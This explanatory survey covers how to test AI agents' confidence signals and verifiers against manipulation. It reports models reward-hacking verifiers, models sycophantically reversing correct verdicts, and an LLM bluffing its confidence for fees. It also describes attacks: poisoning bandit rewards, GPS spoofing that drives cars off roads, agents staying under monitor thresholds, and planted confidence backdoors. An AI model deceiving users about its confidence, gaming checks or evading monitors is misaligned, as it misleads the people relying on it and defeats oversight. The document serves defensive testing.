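Criticism can also act as an attack on confidence. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, asked five Gemini models how sure they were that a piece of code met each of its requirements, then complained about the code without naming a fault. Their confidence fell about equally for requirements the code met and those it failed, so the complaint made the models less sure without helping them find the errors. The models reversed 12.2% of their correct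 "met" verdicts. When shown the earlier assessment and a rule for using it, they reversed only one of 6,130. The assessment helped much more when it came before the criticism. In a separate test on 75 sound reports, false criticism led the models to spoil 41. Writing the assessment before reading the criticism cut this to 9, but writing it afterward cut it only to 34.

A test of the insurer's agent should therefore pair every false criticism with a valid one of the same style and length, and report how often the agent accepts each kind. It should separately vary whether the criticism comes with no evidence, an invented source or a real but irrelevant document. The tester also needs to record what the agent does, because it may apologise for refusing a claim and still not pay, or defend the refusal and pay anyway.

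### Testing a verifier before relying on it

Fuzzing means generating large numbers of awkward inputs to find ones a program mishandles. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied fuzzing to programs that check answers. The checkers contained deliberate but realistic bugs, such as accepting a maths answer if the right number appeared anywhere in the text. They accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong code. Stricter versions accepted none. Ray built the bugs, the test cases and the fixes around the same list of mistakes, so the zeros are little evidence of how the stricter versions would handle mistakes not on the list.

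A verifier may also accept zero wrong inputs because it could not parse them. In one replay, a widely used format checker accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them and so never judged their content. A fuzzing report therefore needs separate counts of inputs the verifier could not parse and those it parsed and rejected. The test also needs valid inputs, because a verifier that rejects everything would otherwise pass.

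Language models can also do the searching. In an audit reported in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three models from early 2026 tried to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. At least one attempt succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), although the models could not see the verifier's code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) also automates the repair by alternating attacks with fixes.

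Another method starts from cases with known verdicts. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the platform behind Gaia2, describes changing a correct series of actions in ways that should either keep it correct or make it wrong. The verifier passes if its verdict changes only when it should. For the insurer, rewording a sound plan should not change its score, but swapping two claimants' invoices should lower it sharply.

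Gaia2 also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 agent runs. The verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were real successes. When a language model alone judged the same runs, only 53% of the runs it accepted were successes. These figures come from agents that had not trained to fool the verifier, so they don't rule out another trick like the code-like strings.

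Since selection depends on ranking, a tester should also measure how often the verifier prefers the worse of two answers. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, call this the selection error. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance level, but a perfect score is 0. They studied explanations of access-control decisions, for which a program can calculate exactly which reasons matter. A verifier that checked only whether the decision was right had a selection error of 0.504, so it could not tell good explanations from bad ones. A verifier that checked whether the stated reasons were sufficient, but did not check for irrelevant ones, had an error of 0.208.

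The verifier with the lower error did more harm in training. A model trained against it learned to list almost every possible reason. The verifier's score for the model ended at 0.940, while the model's true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The verifier that checked only decisions gave nearly every output full marks, so the model trained against it learned little and ended with a true score of 0.714. A tester therefore needs to know how often a verifier makes mistakes and whether those mistakes tend to be generous. In repeat runs, the generous verifier always did some harm, but the amount varied too much to predict from the test.

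Diverse stress tests are meant to find many kinds of failure instead of many versions of one. Shihab and Afrin sorted edits into 25 cells by type and size, and kept the most damaging edit found in each. The share of cells that are safe after repairs limits only the average damage and the number of unsafe cells. If repairs make 24 of 25 cells perfectly safe and the last still allows a gain of 0.3, coverage is 96% and the average gain is 0.012, but an attacker who finds the last cell still gets 0.3. In a simulation with 576 cells, covering 96% of them left the worst remaining weakness at 62% of its original severity.

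A limit on the worst case needs two further facts. Every possible attack must lie within some distance r of a tested one, and the gain must not change by more than L per unit of distance. If no tested attack gains more than ε, then:

worst possible gain ≤ ε + L × r

Shihab and Afrin proved this bound but did not establish L or r for real text, and they present their figures for Qwen as diagnostics rather than guarantees. The difference matters because attacks still worked after they trained the model further to repair it. A new round succeeded on two to four of 54 problems, down from eight, but the largest gain fell only from 0.33 to about 0.2.

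Quality scores that pass a test on random cases can still fail when the system chooses among many drafts. As in the fraud test, 300 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. If one draft in 100 has a flaw that would make it win, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 drafts has such a flaw. The insurer should therefore test the whole selection process with the number of drafts it will use in practice, and have people check the winning plans against the claim files.

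If an agent will train against the verifier, the test also needs a trial training run. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a maths verifier that performed well on fixed answers. At each checkpoint in training, the researchers had GPT-4o independently score answers to 1,000 questions. Training eventually collapsed, but the verifier's scores had diverged from GPT-4o's after about 450 iterations, so a trial that stopped at 400 would have missed the divergence.

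## Testing agents that learn their confidence from rewards or sensors

Some agents update their confidence as they work, using rewards from earlier choices or readings from several sensors. An attacker can change that confidence by altering the rewards or readings, without touching the model or the text it reads. Most of the evidence comes from systems simpler than language-model agents, such as bandit algorithms and the positioning software in self-driving cars. The calculation behind the confidence is easier to follow in these systems.

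### Choosing a strategy by trial and reward

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it doesn't know, and it sees only the reward of the option it chose. It has to try each option often enough to find the best one, but it gets less reward on average when it tries a worse one. An agent that learns which strategy to use faces the same problem. For each claim, the insurer's agent might verify the repair cost with a pricing tool or answer from memory, and its reward would be a score for the finished decision. If a learned reward model gives the score, that model's weaknesses also affect the agent's choice of strategy.

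The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the option with the highest estimated reward plus an uncertainty bonus. In UCB1, a standard version for rewards between 0 and 1, the total for each option is:

**average recorded reward + √(2 ln t / n)**

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried this option. The bonus starts large, shrinks with each try, and grows slowly between tries, so the agent never gives up on an option entirely.

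Suppose verifying earns 0.8 on average and answering from memory earns 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, UCB1 would answer from memory about 160 times and verify about 9,840 times. These counts, and the similar ones below, are those that make the two strategies' UCB1 totals equal at round 10,000, ignoring random variation in the rewards.

### Why lowering a rival's rewards is cheap

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studied an attacker who sees each of an agent's choices and the resulting reward, and can change the reward before the agent records it. Such an attack is plausible in large recommendation systems, which often choose options, collect rewards and update the learner in separate places. The attacker wants the agent to choose a target option that is not the best, and doesn't need to know any option's true average reward.

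The paper's version of UCB has a bonus of 3σ√(ln t / n), where σ measures how noisy the rewards are. Leaving out small corrections for noise, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whenever the agent chooses a rival option, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to keep the rival's recorded average at least Δ₀ below the target's.
2. The agent chooses the rival again only when the rival's bonus makes up the difference, so 3σ√(ln t / n) must be at least Δ₀.
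3. Squaring and rearranging gives n ≤ 9σ² ln t / Δ₀², so the number of tries grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.
4. The attacker pays only on those tries. If the rival's true average is Δ above the target's, each try costs about Δ + Δ₀, so the total cost also grows with the logarithm.

The attacker could also steer the agent by raising the target's rewards. But the agent would then choose the target in nearly every round, and the attacker would have to alter the reward each time.

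In the insurer's case, the attacker wants the agent to answer from memory. If the attacker sets every recorded reward for verifying to 0, memory leads by 0.5. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved in 2002 that UCB1 tries an option that trails by Δ at most this many times on average in T rounds:

8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

With T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.5, the guaranteed limit is about 300 tries, or 3% of rounds, but the actual number would be nearer 60.

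| What the attacker records | Times the agent verifies | Rewards altered | Total change to rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 9,840 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 for every verification | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.4 for every verification | 880 | 880 | 350 |
| 0.9 for every answer from memory | 880 | 9,120 | 3,650 |

The attacker needs a smaller total reduction in rewards when each reduction is large, because the agent then tries verifying again less often. Altering about 60 rewards in 10,000 cuts the agent's true reward from about 7,950 to 5,020.

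Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, took this logic to its limit. Suppose the agent tries the rival c times in T rounds. To keep the agent away after that, the attacker must have lowered the rival's average by Δ plus its bonus, which takes a total change of:

c × (Δ + 3σ√(ln T / c)) = cΔ + 3σ√(c ln T)

The total is smallest when c is small, so an attacker minimizes it by making a few very large reductions early on. Zuo's attack needs a total reduction roughly proportional to √log T and works without knowing T in advance. Zuo also proved that no successful attack on UCB can use a smaller total, apart from factors that grow extremely slowly. Increasing T from 10,000 rounds to 100 million doubles log T but raises √log T by only 41%.

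Random choices make an agent somewhat harder to steer. The ε-greedy algorithm usually picks the option with the best average but occasionally picks one at random, so it keeps trying the rival. The attacker must therefore change the rewards by a total at least proportional to log T. Zuo concludes that UCB may be the easiest of the common algorithms to exploit.

In a simulation by Jun and colleagues with two options and 10 million rounds, UCB chose the worse option 156 times without an attack. Under attack, it chose that option in all but two rounds. One of those two rounds came before the attack began, so the attacker altered at most one reward.

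A reduction that large is possible only if rewards have no lower limit, and Jun and colleagues note that bounded rewards need a new analysis. With a floor of 0, the attacker in the insurer's case cannot rely on a single reduction, and the total reduction needed grows with log T instead of the square root of log T, which is still small. The attacker in both papers also sees every choice and reward, which few outsiders could do. Other researchers have designed bandit algorithms that tolerate some corruption.

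The timing of an attack matters more than either formula for the attacker's effort suggests. If the attacker starts after 10,000 honest rounds, the average for verifying rests on about 9,840 tries, and the attacker needs about 5,900 zeros to bring it down to 0.5. The agent is therefore most exposed when it is new or when a reset has just erased its history. A new tool is exposed for the same reason, even in an old agent.

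### How sensor fusion sets its weights

An agent with several sensors has to combine readings that disagree. If their errors are independent, the most precise weighted average gives each reading a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance, the usual measure of how widely its errors spread. Suppose a car's laser scanner places it with a variance of 0.01 square metres and GPS does so with a variance of 0.09. The weight of GPS is:

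(1/0.09) / (1/0.01 + 1/0.09) = 0.10

If the scanner's variance rises to 0.81, perhaps because of rain or an outdated map, the weight of GPS becomes 0.90, even though GPS is no more accurate than before. A false GPS reading that is 1 metre off now moves the estimate by 90 centimetres instead of 10.

A Kalman filter applies the same rule over time, with its own running estimate in place of one sensor. Many filters also reject a reading as an outlier if its squared distance from the running estimate, divided by the sum of their variances, exceeds 3.841. This is the same as rejecting readings more than 1.96 standard deviations away.

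The outlier test becomes more lenient as the filter gives GPS more weight. When the running estimate has a variance of 0.01, the filter accepts a GPS reading up to 0.62 metres away, and at a weight of 0.10 that reading can move the estimate by about 0.06 metres. When the variance is 0.81, the filter accepts a reading up to 1.86 metres away, which can move the estimate by 1.67 metres.

That last update lowers the filter's variance to 0.081, because the filter treated the reading as good. If the scanner's variance then returns to 0.01, the test accepts scanner readings only within 0.59 metres of the filter's estimate. The estimate is 1.67 metres off, so the filter rejects the scanner's correct readings as outliers and relies on GPS alone.

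### The take-over effect in self-driving cars

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) named this the take-over effect in *Drift with Devil*. They found it in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, which runs a taxi service in China. Apollo's filter combines GPS, a laser scanner and motion sensors, and its reported average error is about 5 centimetres.

The team first searched for the most damaging false GPS readings in ten-second windows of a recorded drive. In 76% of the windows, combining sensors kept even the best attack from shifting the position estimate by 0.895 metres, the distance needed to leave a local road. But in 14% of the windows, the shift exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. These windows tended to begin when both the filter's uncertainty and the scanner's reported uncertainty were high. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, no attack shifted the estimate by more than 8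 centimetres.

An attacker can't see the filter's uncertainty, so the team's attack, FusionRipper, finds these moments by probing. The attacker follows the car and transmits false GPS signals with a small constant offset. If the car begins to drift towards the edge of its lane, the filter is probably in an uncertain period, and the attacker increases the offset exponentially. The car steers to correct the false error in its estimated position, and so leaves its lane.

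Waiting for the right moment makes a large difference. If each ten-second window had an independent 14% chance of being vulnerable, two minutes would contain at least one such window 84% of the time. These are the results on the recorded Baidu drive for attacks of up to two minutes:

| Attack | Car leaves the road | Car enters the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
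| Growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Over six recorded drives, FusionRipper took the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Those figures use the best attack settings for each drive, which an attacker would not know beforehand. When the team chose settings from four drives and tried them on a fifth, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%, which are more realistic for an actual attack.

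Shen and colleagues worked with recorded data and a simulator, and did not transmit false signals to a real self-driving car. Apollo's filter was the only production-quality one they could obtain. The attack defeated two simpler filters every time, but random offsets also defeated them in most attempts, so those results add little evidence about the take-over effect. On five of the six drives, the team lacked the map that the scanner needs, so they had the scanner report the car's true position. The attack still worked, so it doesn't depend on errors in the position the scanner reports.

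### Speed and acceleration

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between the motion sensors' readings and the take-over effect, but Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Ghost Navigator*. When a car accelerates, the filter's prediction of its next position becomes less certain, so the filter gives more weight to new readings, including those from GPS. In simulations without sensor noise, false readings shifted the estimate about 16% further than expected when the car was accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The shift was also larger at higher constant speeds, but levelled off above 15 metres per second.

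Zhang and colleagues therefore attack when the car pulls away or cruises fast, which an observer can see from outside. In their comparison on Baidu data, this attack forced the car off the road in 82.0% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in 73.5%, compared with 59.5% and 45.5% for FusionRipper. Forcing the car off the road took an average of 16.6 seconds, compared with 20.2 seconds for FusionRipper.

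The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Both attacks in this comparison were tested with large errors in the false signals. When Shen and colleagues tripled the signal errors in their own test, FusionRipper still succeeded in 84.3% and 74.2% of attempts, almost the same as the newer attack. Zhang and colleagues also modelled the attacker's reaction time, which may account for some of the difference. Their attack began only once the car was accelerating or cruising, while FusionRipper could begin anywhere, so the shorter times exclude any wait for a suitable moment.

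The newer study tested the attack on a real vehicle, which hit the kerb. The vehicle travelled at no more than 4 metres per second, and the team fed false readings into its software instead of transmitting them. The evidence that motion affects the weight given to GPS is good, but neither study tested the attack on a real car at ordinary road speed.

### False reports that stay below a detection limit

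An outlier test also counts any false reading inside its limit as normal, so an attacker can aim to stay within that limit. *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation* (2025) reports another GPS attack that passes the usual test and takes a car off the road. The same approach works against a planner that relies on reports from other machines.

*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, August 2026) simulates a fleet of self-driving taxis with real demand data from San Francisco. A central planner assigns each passenger to a taxi using the positions the taxis report. A compromised taxi claims to be at a pickup point, receives the passenger's request and never serves it. To avoid suspicion, it keeps its reported position within a limited distance of its true one, and it favours requests that an honest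 taxi was about to serve.

A fleet of 35 honest taxis could just keep up with demand. Adding one compromised taxi made the numbers of waiting requests and cancellations grow throughout two simulated days, if the taxi could misreport its position by a large enough distance. Misreporting by a shorter distance still did lasting harm and was harder to tell from honest reporting. A larger fleet with spare capacity might have kept up despite the attack.

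The planner's monitor gave each taxi a trust score for its reported positions, averaged over 67 minutes. Honest taxis averaged 0.763, and the monitor removed any taxi below 0.673. A compromised taxi could therefore stay in the fleet if its false reports lowered its average by less than about 0.09.

A second monitor tracked behaviour, such as completed pickups and requests that expired after a taxi accepted them, instead of positions. It was slower, but it caught taxis whose reported positions looked normal. Using both monitors gave the lowest cost, though neither could undo the cancellations that happened before it had enough evidence to act. A planner that planned only ten minutes ahead sometimes failed to recover even after the monitors had removed the compromised taxis.

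These results depend on two favourable assumptions. The position monitor compared each report with the taxi's true position, which a real system would have to get from an independent source. The compromised taxis also never served anyone, and Francos and colleagues leave open how well the behaviour monitor would do against taxis that mix honest service with sabotage.

### Tests for corrupted evidence

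The bandit and the car's filter both fail by applying their rules correctly to corrupted evidence. UCB should avoid an option whose recorded rewards are all zero, and a filter should rely on GPS when the scanner is unsure. Both will therefore pass a test that checks only whether the software implements its formula.

The agent's own records will not reveal the problem either. Under the attack on verification, UCB's estimate for verifying is 0 and every recorded reward is 0, so the estimate matches the records exactly. In the worked example of sensor fusion, the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.28 metres while its estimate is 1.67 metres off, almost six times that. The tester needs a source of truth that the attack cannot reach, such as people's verdicts on a sample of claims or a separately surveyed position.

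For an agent that learns from rewards, the tester replays its choices in a simulator and alters the rewards on their way into the log:

1. Lower the rewards of the best option, then separately raise those of the target, and record how many rewards must change before the agent's usual choice does.
2. Start the attack at the beginning, after a long honest period, and just after a reset or the addition of a new tool.
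3. Send a reward far outside the permitted range. If the log accepts −50 on a scale from 0 to 1, one false record may be enough.
4. Make the tool fail instead of changing the log. An attacker who can make the pricing tool time out may produce genuine zeros, which no check on the log would catch.

For an agent that combines sources, the tester should change each source's stated uncertainty separately from its content. Suppose the insurer's agent estimates a repair cost from a photograph, with a standard deviation of $100, and from a garage's invoice, with a standard deviation of $300. The invoice then has a weight of 0.10. If the true cost is $1,000 and the invoice is for $1,500, the estimate is $1,050. A blurred photograph might raise the first standard deviation to $900, which gives the invoice a weight of 0.90 and an estimate of $1,450. The outlier test would accept this invoice even with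 the clear photograph, because it would then allow the two sources to differ by about $620. The claimant supplies both documents and needs to falsify only the invoice, so a test that alters the invoice alone would find the $50 overpayment but miss the $450 one.

The tester should also start the attack at many points in time and report the share of attempts that succeed, the weight of each source, and how often the filter rejected each source. The tester should test slow drift separately, because an outlier check that stops a sudden jump may accept the same change in small steps.

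Finally, the tester should measure how much harm an attacker can do while staying just under each detection limit. If the insurer investigates any garage whose invoices average more than $150 above the insurer's estimates, a garage that adds $140 to each of 500 invoices can collect an extra $70,000 without being investigated. Lowering the limit reduces that sum but means investigating more honest garages, so the insurer needs to know the size of both effects to set the limit.

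## Checking confidence reported by another party

The attacks on the insurer so far tamper with what an honest system reads, such as a claim, a log of rewards or a sensor. But the party that produces the confidence signal may also be dishonest. The insurer may buy its model from a supplier, pay an outside agent for each task, or combine the votes of agents that other companies run. Any of these parties may gain if the insurer believes a false confidence signal.

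### A model with a planted trigger

A supplier can train a model to change its confidence only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built an early backdoor of this kind. Their attacker needs a clean copy of a language model but doesn't need to know how its developer trained it. The attacker records the model's own answers to 2,000 multiple-choice questions, puts the trigger in half of the training examples, and fine-tunes the model to minimise:

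λ × D_KL(U ‖ P) + cross-entropy on the original answers

U is a uniform distribution over the answer options, P is the model's distribution when the trigger is present, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The D_KL term flattens the distribution, while the cross-entropy term keeps the original answer the most probable. On a question with six options, confidence can fall to just above 1/6 (about 0.17). In the insurer's choice between paying and refusing, it can fall to just above 0.50, so every claim that contains the trigger would go to a reviewer.

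A short trigger string raised uncertainty on every test question for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% of questions for Yi-34B. A small change in the prompt's wording or a rewrite in Shakespearean style worked about as well. These success rates count any rise in uncertainty, however small, so they don't show how far confidence fell. Zeng and colleagues checked the answers by comparing accuracy, which can stay level if some right answers become wrong and as many wrong ones become right. On medical questions, which were outside the training set, the success rate on Mistral was only 57.2%.

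The team tried three defences on Mistral. Fine-tuning the model on another 2,000 clean examples left the attack's success rate at 100%, and deleting words that raised the prompt's perplexity left it at 98%. Removing the 20% of parameters closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%. All four models are several generations old, and the experiments cover only multiple-choice questions.

Newer detectors may be designed for a different kind of backdoor. *ConfGuard* (2025), which presents one such detector, describes a backdoored model as one that produces the attacker's desired output when the trigger appears. A backdoor that changes the confidence but not the answer doesn't fit that description. *ConfGuard* also distinguishes triggers that an attacker inserts from common words that ordinary users type without knowing their effect. For the insurer, such a word could be the name of a garage. A supplier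 who owned a rival garage could use it to send all of the first garage's customers to the slow queue.

The training objective does not require U to be uniform. If U put nearly all the probability on one answer, the same method might raise confidence. That would be more useful to a fraudster, but Zeng and colleagues tested only the attack that lowers confidence.

### False uncertainty as a way to refuse people

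A lender that openly rejects a group of applicants may face a discrimination case. It could instead make its model report low confidence for them, then send them through a review so slow that many give up. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) call this attack Mirage in *Confidential Guardian*. It needs no trigger, because the applicants' own details lower the model's confidence.

The lender trains the model normally on everyone outside the chosen group. For people in the group, it trains the model towards a target that gives the right answer a probability of:

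ε + (1 − ε)/C

Each wrong answer gets a target probability of (1 − ε)/C, where C is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no loan decision with ε = 0.2, the target confidence in the right answer is 0.60. A positive ε keeps the right answer's probability slightly higher than that of any wrong answer. When the researchers set ε to 0, accuracy for the targeted loan applicants fell from 93.6% to 51.3%, a drop that an ordinary accuracy audit would catch.

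With a positive ε, accuracy hardly moved:

| Task | Targeted group | Share of cases | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married, in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |
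| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Type of object in a picture | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |

### An audit that keeps the model secret

The attack leaves a mark, because the model is right far more often than its confidence in the group implies. An auditor could measure this directly, but the provider may refuse to hand over its model. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The audit has four steps:

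1. The provider commits to its model. The commitment works like a sealed envelope: the auditor can't read the parameters, and the provider can't change them later without detection.
2. The provider runs the model on a set of labelled reference cases and proves that each probability came from the committed model.
3. The protocol sorts the cases into bins by confidence. For each bin, it keeps hidden totals of the number of cases, their confidence and the number of right answers.
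4. The provider proves whether the gap between accuracy and average confidence is within a public limit, α, in every bin. The auditor learns only "pass" or "fail".

The audit needs a calibration test as well as proof of correct inference. Rabanser and colleagues prove that a provider can alter a standard network's raw scores inside any chosen range of inputs, such as ages 18 to 35, while leaving all other outputs exactly as they were. The altered network gives misleading confidence even when it is run correctly.

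In the stronger version of the audit, the auditor supplies the reference cases and both sides can see them. The provider can instead use its own hidden data, which keeps both the model and the data secret, but the auditor must then trust the provider to choose representative cases.

The time and communication required depend on the size of the model. For the small loan model, each case took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication on a laptop, so 9,000 cases take about an hour. The age model would take an estimated 333 seconds per photograph, or about 18 days for the 4,741 photographs in the test set. A large language model has far more parameters than either.

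### What the audit can miss

Suppose a dishonest insurer wants to delay claims from one district. Its agent is right on 94% of them, but the insurer has trained it to give each a confidence of 0.60. The agent also gives 0.60 to 100 claims from elsewhere and is right on 60 of them, as it should be. The result of the audit depends on how many of the district's claims the auditor happens to include in a reference set of about 10,000:

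| Claims from the district | Accuracy in the 0.60 bin | Gap | Contribution to overall ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82.7% | 0.227 | 0.0068 |
| 50 | 71.3% | 0.113 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 63.1% | 0.031 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 60.0% | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.05 per bin, the audit catches the insurer only in the top two rows. Rabanser and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed members of the targeted group from their reference data. Even with the whole group missing, the models were still slightly underconfident, probably because the attack had also affected similar cases outside the group. If a provider altered only the chosen range, as their proof allows, the remaining data would not show even this slight underconfidence.

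There is another reason the experiments may make detection look easier than it is. An attack that changes the model's output on only 1% of cases can raise the ECE by at most 0.02. In the test with willow trees, which were 1% of the pictures, the ECE rose by 0.116. Most of that rise must have come from other pictures, so the retraining had disturbed the model's confidence in general. A more careful attacker might avoid this and be harder to detect.

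The limit on calibration error has to apply to each bin. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an overall ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, and at 0.03 the loan and income models would both pass after the attack. Applying the same limit to each bin would catch both, because their gaps in the targeted bins were 0.114 and 0.092. But a strict limit per bin needs many cases. If a bin has 25 cases and a true accuracy of 60%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A well-calibrated model could easily fail, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate rather than proof of an attack.

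A provider can also weaken the attack until it is only just strong enough to keep confidence below the threshold. With ε = 0.5, the target confidence for a loan decision is 0.75, still below a threshold of 0.80. At this setting, the gap in the targeted bin fell from 0.114 to 0.073.

Even with complete reference data, an auditor can miss misreported confidence, because errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose the dishonest insurer also reports a confidence of 0.60 for 680 claims on which its agent is right only half the time. Together with the 200 claims from the district, the agent is right on 528 of 880, or exactly 60%, so the bin passes the check. The 680 claims would have gone to review anyway, so the insurer loses nothing. Separate bins for each district would reveal the gap of 0.34 between confidence and accuracy in that district, but the auditor has to think of checking by district.

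The audit also tests the model that the provider committed to, which may not be the one it uses on customers. To show that the two are the same, the provider would have to prove that each live decision came from the committed model.

### An agent that is paid to be chosen

A provider can misreport its model's estimates without tampering with the model. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that knows its chance of success and earns a fee of 0.10 whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. A finished task is worth 1. The user can also do the task herself, which always works but costs her 0.50 in effort.

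She gets 0.50 by doing the task herself and p − 0.10 by delegating it to an agent that succeeds with probability p, so she should delegate when p is above 0.60. This is Chow's rule with λ = 0.40. In the experiments, the agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. Each time it persuades her to delegate a hard task, it earns 0.10 and she loses 0.45 on average.

Only the risk of losing future work restrains the agent. The game has two rounds, and at the start the user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how often it gets easy tasks. She updates her beliefs about both after each round, but she learns whether the agent succeeded only if she delegated the task. She therefore never sees an agent fail at a task after it admits to low confidence.

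Honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail. The agent would therefore bluff, because it would lose nothing by doing so.

In the last round, a dishonest agent has no future work to lose, so it always reports high confidence. The user may still delegate, but only because some agents are honest. Suppose half of agents are honest and half of tasks are easy. Then 50% of all tasks are easy and reported as easy, and another 25% are hard but reported as easy by dishonest agents. A confident report is followed by success 61.7% of the time, just enough for the user to delegate. If all agents were dishonest, the figure would be 50% and she would stop delegating.

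In the first round, the agent gives weight δ to today's fee and 1 − δ to tomorrow's. If one failure would ruin the agent's reputation, a bluff on a hard task gains δ but has a 0.85 probability of losing 1 − δ. The agent therefore always bluffs on hard tasks when δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ), or δ above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs on only some of them. But an agent whose reputation can survive a failure bluffs on all hard tasks, however patient it is, so a good reputation can make its reports less reliable. In equilibrium, agents may also understate their confidence, but only if the user believes that most agents are dishonest.

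Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success for each task. These are the shares of hard tasks on which it reported high confidence:

| Agent's reputation | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure would ruin it: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| One failure would ruin it: equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
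| It can survive a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| It can survive a failure: equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model bluffed more once δ passed 0.46, as the theory predicts for a fragile reputation, but it also did so when its reputation was safe. When the user was certain to delegate after a confident report, the model underestimated her trust and put the chance at 68% on average. Across all conditions, including those where she would not delegate in the last round, it bluffed on 56% of hard tasks and almost never understated an easy one.

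The prompt told the model that it was a "strategic" agent, that its report need not be true and that it should maximise its payoff. The experiment shows how well one model follows an incentive to mislead, but gives little evidence about whether a model would mislead without such a prompt. A user who took the reports at face value lost between 68 and 85% of what she could have gained from an honest agent, depending on which of six versions of the prompt the model received.

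The effect carried over to real maths questions, where the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. Its average confidence was 9.6 points above its accuracy when it was asked plainly, and 19.2 points above in the game. Its reported confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as the difference in average confidence between them fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. When the model gave a confidence of 0.90 or more, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% in it.

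A user can recover only part of the loss by being sceptical of the reports. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, in the version of the prompt with a 68% loss, 71% of that loss comes from information the reports no longer contain. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would lose about 48% of the possible gain, because she could not tell which reports were bluffs.

### Votes weighted by confidence

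When several agents vote, a false confidence report affects the whole group. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* why weighting by confidence can help. In the model of debate they build on, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one to an answer's tally each time it hears a vote for that answer. If 60% of votes are right, 60% of the additions go to the right answer, and on average the agent's belief does not change.

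Weighting the votes by confidence changes this. Suppose 60% of the votes are right, and right votes have an average confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5. The right answer then receives about 0.48/(0.48 + 0.20), or 71%, of the added weight, and belief moves towards it. Zhu and colleagues prove that weighted debate improves beliefs on average if the agents are identical, all hear one another, and confidence is positively correlated with correctness. If right votes instead averaged 0.5 and wrong ones 0.8, the right answer would receive only 48% of the added weight, and debate would move the group away from the truth.

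When agents were honest, sharing confidence usually improved accuracy, but often only slightly. Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to report calibrated confidence and to use the confidence other agents reported. Across six question sets, accuracy ranged from 0.1 percentage points below that of a plain majority vote to 6.2 points above it, and it improved in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

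A dishonest agent can break the correlation between confidence and accuracy by reporting whatever confidence it chooses. Suppose three honest agents vote to refuse a fraudulent insurance claim, each with a confidence of 0.6, and two dishonest agents vote to pay it, each with a confidence of 1.0. If the insurer weights votes by confidence, the honest votes total 1.8 and the dishonest votes total 2.0, so it pays the claim. With unweighted votes, it would have refused by three to two.

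Log-odds weights, which are ideal for honest, independent agents, are even easier to exploit. Three honest votes at 0.6 confidence have a weight of about 0.41 each, or 1.22 in total. A dishonest agent that claims 0.80 gets a weight of 1.39, which is enough to outvote all three, and one that claims 1.0 gets infinite weight.

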